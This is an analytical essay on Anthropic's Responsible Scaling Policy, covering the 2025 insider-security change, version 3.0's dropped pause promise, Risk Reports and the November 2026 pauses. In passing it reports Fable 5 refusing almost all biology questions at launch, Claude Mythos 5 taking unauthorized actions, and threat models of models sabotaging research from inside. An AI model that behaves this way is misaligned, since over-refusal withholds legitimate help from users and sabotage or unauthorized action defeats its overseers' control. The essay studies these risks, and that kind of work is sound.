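The other objection concerned security. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the group of employees that ASL-3 security had to protect the weights from. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 excluded everyone working for a foreign state and all "sophisticated insiders", whatever their motive.

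The new definition of a sophisticated insider covered anyone, almost regardless of skill, who had ongoing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic still had to guard against employees without such access.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each threshold that requires ASL-3 security. For weapons, Anthropic argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights would not change the risk much. For AI that automates research, the company was mainly worried that a model would sabotage its work from inside, which doesn't require theft. On its updates page, Anthropic called the change a "minor revision".

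Critics doubted that the exclusion was minor. Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees it covered, and if "systems that process model weights" included ordinary research tools, it could cover a large share of the technical staff. They also pointed out that outside hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that is not secure against its own researchers may therefore not be secure against organized criminals, and the policy still required protection against them.

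They also argued that, for automated research, theft would matter even if sabotage were the larger danger. ASL-3 security has to suffice until a model reaches the next threshold, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Well before then, a stolen model could help a less careful developer speed up its own research.

The timing also raised suspicion. Anthropic relaxed the security standard a week before the launch, and it is unclear why it needed to if it already met the old one. The company might have been out of compliance once it found that it could not rule out ASL-3. There are innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, and nobody outside the company has shown a breach. Critics conceded that the immediate danger from Opus 4 was modest and that other developers had weaker policies. In the forum discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly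 Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, one commenter called the insider change a more significant retreat than the one over ASL-4.

That judgment seems right. Anthropic's argument about weapons is reasonable, and requiring a second person's approval gave some protection against a rogue researcher. But this change lowered a requirement that was about to apply, whereas the ASL-4 change removed a promise about future models. As RSO, Kaplan shared responsibility with the chief executive for both proposing the easier requirement and judging that Anthropic had met it.

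This also limits what can be learned from the launch about the policy as a whole. Perrigo called it the policy's "first real test", and Kaplan hoped that other companies would follow if Anthropic could constrain itself without losing money. "We really don't want to impact customers," he had said earlier that month. Anthropic showed that the prospect of a delay could push it to build substantial safeguards in time, but it did not have to show that it would hold back a profitable model if the safeguards were late.

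### Do the protections still apply?

Anthropic still uses ASL-3 protections in 2026, and its concern about biology has grown. The company now distinguishes help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same ASL-3 protections as Claude Opus 4.8. According to GovAI, the company has committed to keeping at least this level of protection for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

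The evidence of uplift is also stronger than it was for Opus 4. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's Biology Safeguards* (August 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor significant help that is not available elsewhere. The safeguards had become much broader than the ones Kaplan described in 2025. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* recounts that Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5, and relaxed the filter only after many complaints about harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can now use Fable 5.2, which has strong biology safeguards, and vetted organizations can apply to use Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with looser restrictions.

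The difficult judgment is now about novel weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". In November, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2 was also below the threshold. In Anthropic's latest trial with expert teams, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what score would have counted as crossing the threshold. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the preceding model, urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run larger human trials and conduct independent risk assessments.

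## Why did Anthropic drop its promise to pause, and has it kept its commitments since?

Anthropic dropped the promise because it concluded that stopping alone would let less careful developers take the lead. It has since published the Risk Reports that it offered in place of the promise. In November 2026 it also held back new models, although its policy apparently did not require it to.

### What version 3.0 changed

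In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, does not include that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks every frontier developer should do.

| Dangerous ability | What Anthropic plans to do on its own | What it recommends for the whole industry |
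|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping expert teams to make novel weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend those protections to more uses, and brief policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security against state-level theft |
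| Sabotage by a widely trusted AI system that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Describe the models' abilities, the monitoring and the overall risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
| Compressing two years of AI progress into one | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, assess the models' alignment and get an outside review | A strong argument that nobody, including state-backed users and the company's own chief executive, could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models would not cause one themselves |

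Anthropic expects, but does not guarantee, that it will itself meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage. For AI that dramatically accelerates research, it expects only to lead the industry in safety practices.

Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, so the change did not weaken any safeguard already in place. GovAI explains that it weakened commitments about future models. For example, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also removed the lower of its two research thresholds, which a model would have crossed by replacing an entry-level researcher. At that point, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

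In exchange, Anthropic promised Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. A Risk Report has to explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The Roadmap lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic does not treat as hard commitments. The company promised to try not to weaken a goal merely because it could not meet it. It also said that if a competitor had more effective protections, it would make a significant effort to match them if the cost was comparable.

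### Kaplan's case for the change

Kaplan defended the new policy in an interview with TIME in February 2026. He argued that pausing alone would help nobody if competitors carried on, that the regulation Anthropic had hoped for had not come, and that it was often unclear from the evidence whether a model had crossed a threshold. He denied that the company had made a U-turn.

His argument about a lone pause depends on how others would react. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) later illustrated similar reasoning with numbers. In the example, AI has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic leads and a 60% chance if a rival does. A pause that only changes who leads therefore lowers the chance by 20 points. But a pause might also persuade rivals or governments to slow down. If that raised the chance to 90%, pausing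 would be better whenever such a response was more than two-thirds likely. Anthropic evidently thought it much less likely than that. GovAI was more hopeful, arguing that a pause would have been a credible warning and could have pushed others to act.

Kaplan's argument also leaves out a benefit he stressed to the Senate in 2023, that the threat of a pause gives a company a reason to solve its safety problems in time. This incentive works whatever rivals do, and it worked for Claude Opus 4, whose safeguards were ready at launch. Anthropic hopes the Roadmap will have the same effect, but missing one of its goals would only embarrass the company, not delay a product as missing a required safeguard would have.

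The incentive fails, however, if nobody can meet the requirement. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, claims that nobody can currently reach the highest level on the think tank RAND's security scale. A pause that depended on reaching it could last for years. Kaplan therefore has a stronger case against open-ended pauses than against short ones.

He was largely right about regulation. California, New York and the EU have laws that build on policies like the RSP, but the laws mostly require developers to assess and report risks, not to stop together. But if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic had a strong reason to campaign for it, and GovAI thought Anthropic did less than its own reasoning called for.

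The unclear evidence is a weaker reason for dropping the promise, because the old policy already required stricter safeguards in uncertain cases. Reaching the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had reached them. Anthropic could also have addressed this flaw by letting someone else decide whether a model had reached a threshold.

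Kaplan's denial of a U-turn is fair for the protections already in force, but it is not convincing for the promise to pause. Karnofsky himself called the move away from that promise the biggest change in version 3.0.

### How firm was the promise?

Anthropic had already weakened the promise once. In October 2024, it added a footnote that widened the exception for extreme emergencies to cover cases where a competitor was careless, even if that competitor was only on track to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds.

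According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and could relax them if its rivals did not adopt similar ones. Under Version 3.0, it starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing. Under the old policy, it would have kept the stronger safeguards by default, but now it must be confident about its rivals before the stricter commitments apply.

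Anthropic made this change before any responsible developer, as far as it knew, had paused while others moved ahead without strong protections. It acknowledged this in version 3.0, but thought such a situation likely enough to prepare for.

Some critics say that Anthropic's staff had presented the promise as binding. One recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees said that the RSP tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied to resist the Sirens. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the promise. These critics argue that if Anthropic could rewrite the policy whenever its leaders disliked the consequences, it should have called the policy a statement of current intentions.

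Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it would pause alone. But he says he always expected the first RSP to change dramatically, as new projects often do. In his earlier writing, he presented such policies mainly as a route to regulation and discussed escape clauses in case competitors did not take part. He also says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom.

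Karnofsky's defense explains his own expectations better than the company's statements. The exception in the 2023 text was extremely narrow, and Kaplan told senators the policy implicitly required a pause. After October 2024 the promise was conditional, so anyone who still described it as absolute was wrong. But the condition was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct the misunderstanding. The critics are right about what the company led people to believe, but they had less reason to assume the promise was permanent, because the Board could always amend the policy.

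### Is the replacement better?

Chris Painter, who works on policy at METR, told TIME he worried about danger building up gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. The old thresholds created such moments, even when the evidence was as unclear as it was for Opus 4. Regular Risk Reports may better record a slow rise in danger, but higher risk does not automatically oblige Anthropic to stop.

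GovAI's Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more positively. They had worried that without the promise to pause, Anthropic would be more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They were also concerned that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

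They changed their minds partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They thought Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use the exception for careless competitors, or drop it openly. Using the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk its own models added, and dropping the promise seemed better than either. They also valued the Risk Reports, because AI models can be dangerous before public release and no other frontier company explained its decisions about internal models in a structured way.

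This is a good argument for honesty about what Anthropic will do, but it does not show that Anthropic needed to promise so little. Williams and Freund themselves suggested setting a minimum budget or staff for the Roadmap's goals, and requiring Board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level. Neither measure would have made Anthropic stop while its rivals continued. Williams and Freund concluded that the new policy's value would depend on how Anthropic carried it out and how other companies responded.

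### The record since February

Anthropic has published Risk Reports as promised. The first came out in February 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay from September, links to a redacted report from August. That interval is at the long end of the promised three to six months. METR's reviews made the reports more useful because outsiders did not have to rely only on Anthropic's own reasoning.

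It is unclear how many of the Roadmap's goals Anthropic has met. The company promised to report its progress and keep old versions of the Roadmap online, so outsiders should be able to see if it drops or softens a goal. They would still have to trust Anthropic's account of much of its security and monitoring work, which it cannot describe fully in public.

Anthropic has also delayed work for reasons other than a missed goal. Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in the summer, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. OpenAI had already disclosed a similar pause.

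In October 2026 Amodei defended Anthropic's record by pointing to decisions that had cost it business. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports him saying that the company had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away firms controlled by China. These examples suggest that Anthropic sometimes puts caution before revenue. They are weaker evidence that it keeps its commitments, because a company can give up some revenue and still break a promise that would cost too much to keep.

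### What Anthropic paused in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced several measures that news reports partly ran together:

- **Public release.** Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that block misuse. Amodei gave no end date in the passage that Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes.
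- **Internal use.** The company delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while staff continued testing and strengthened their monitoring and controls.
- **Pretraining.** It postponed the first and longest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, and may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.
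- **Use in AI research.** It will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop later ones.

The six weeks therefore apply to pretraining, although Johnson's article applies them to the release of a model. Anthropic did not stop all AI development, and the release pause covers only new models.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls these steps "voluntary and unilateral". Amodei says Anthropic decided to require a higher standard before training its next generation of models, and that no safety or security incident caused the delay. The release pause is closer to an RSP commitment, since Anthropic has to keep its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as the original ones. But Amodei cited the standard that Anthropic believes more capable models require, not a rule in the policy.

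The pretraining delay may barely slow AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that the delay would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can still improve its methods. Lifland estimated that if the company kept up the 14-day wait throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. These estimates do not measure the benefit Amodei emphasized, which is better security and alignment before training begins.

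Outsiders also cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose such a trick. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports stronger evidence of a real sacrifice. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. Investors did not seem worried, as the newly listed company's shares rose about 7% when the market opened.

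The announcement came after a difficult month for Anthropic's reputation. According to Nolan, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day the company's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the company would make that judgment itself. He favors a law that would hold the whole industry to a rule much like the one Anthropic would no longer keep alone. It would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds until their safeguards catch up. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers this to limiting the computing power for AI research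 because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. Kaplan made nearly the same argument for the RSP to the Senate in 2023.

### Kaplan's search for a shared limit

Four days later, Kaplan discussed how several companies could slow down together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on their models. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published data on Anthropic's models of a kind that companies rarely share.

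The proposed limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, the prediction error at the center of Kaplan's work on scaling laws. Researchers often express it as perplexity. A perplexity of eight means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely options. Lower values indicate a better model.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, and writes that a complete system would have to mitigate them. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models considerably more capable.

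If all the leading laboratories observed the same limit, Kaplan's objection to pausing alone would no longer apply. But under Pachocki's proposal, each company would adopt the limits individually. Each would need some way to check the others' measurements and a reason to expect the others not to rewrite their promises when a limit became burdensome.
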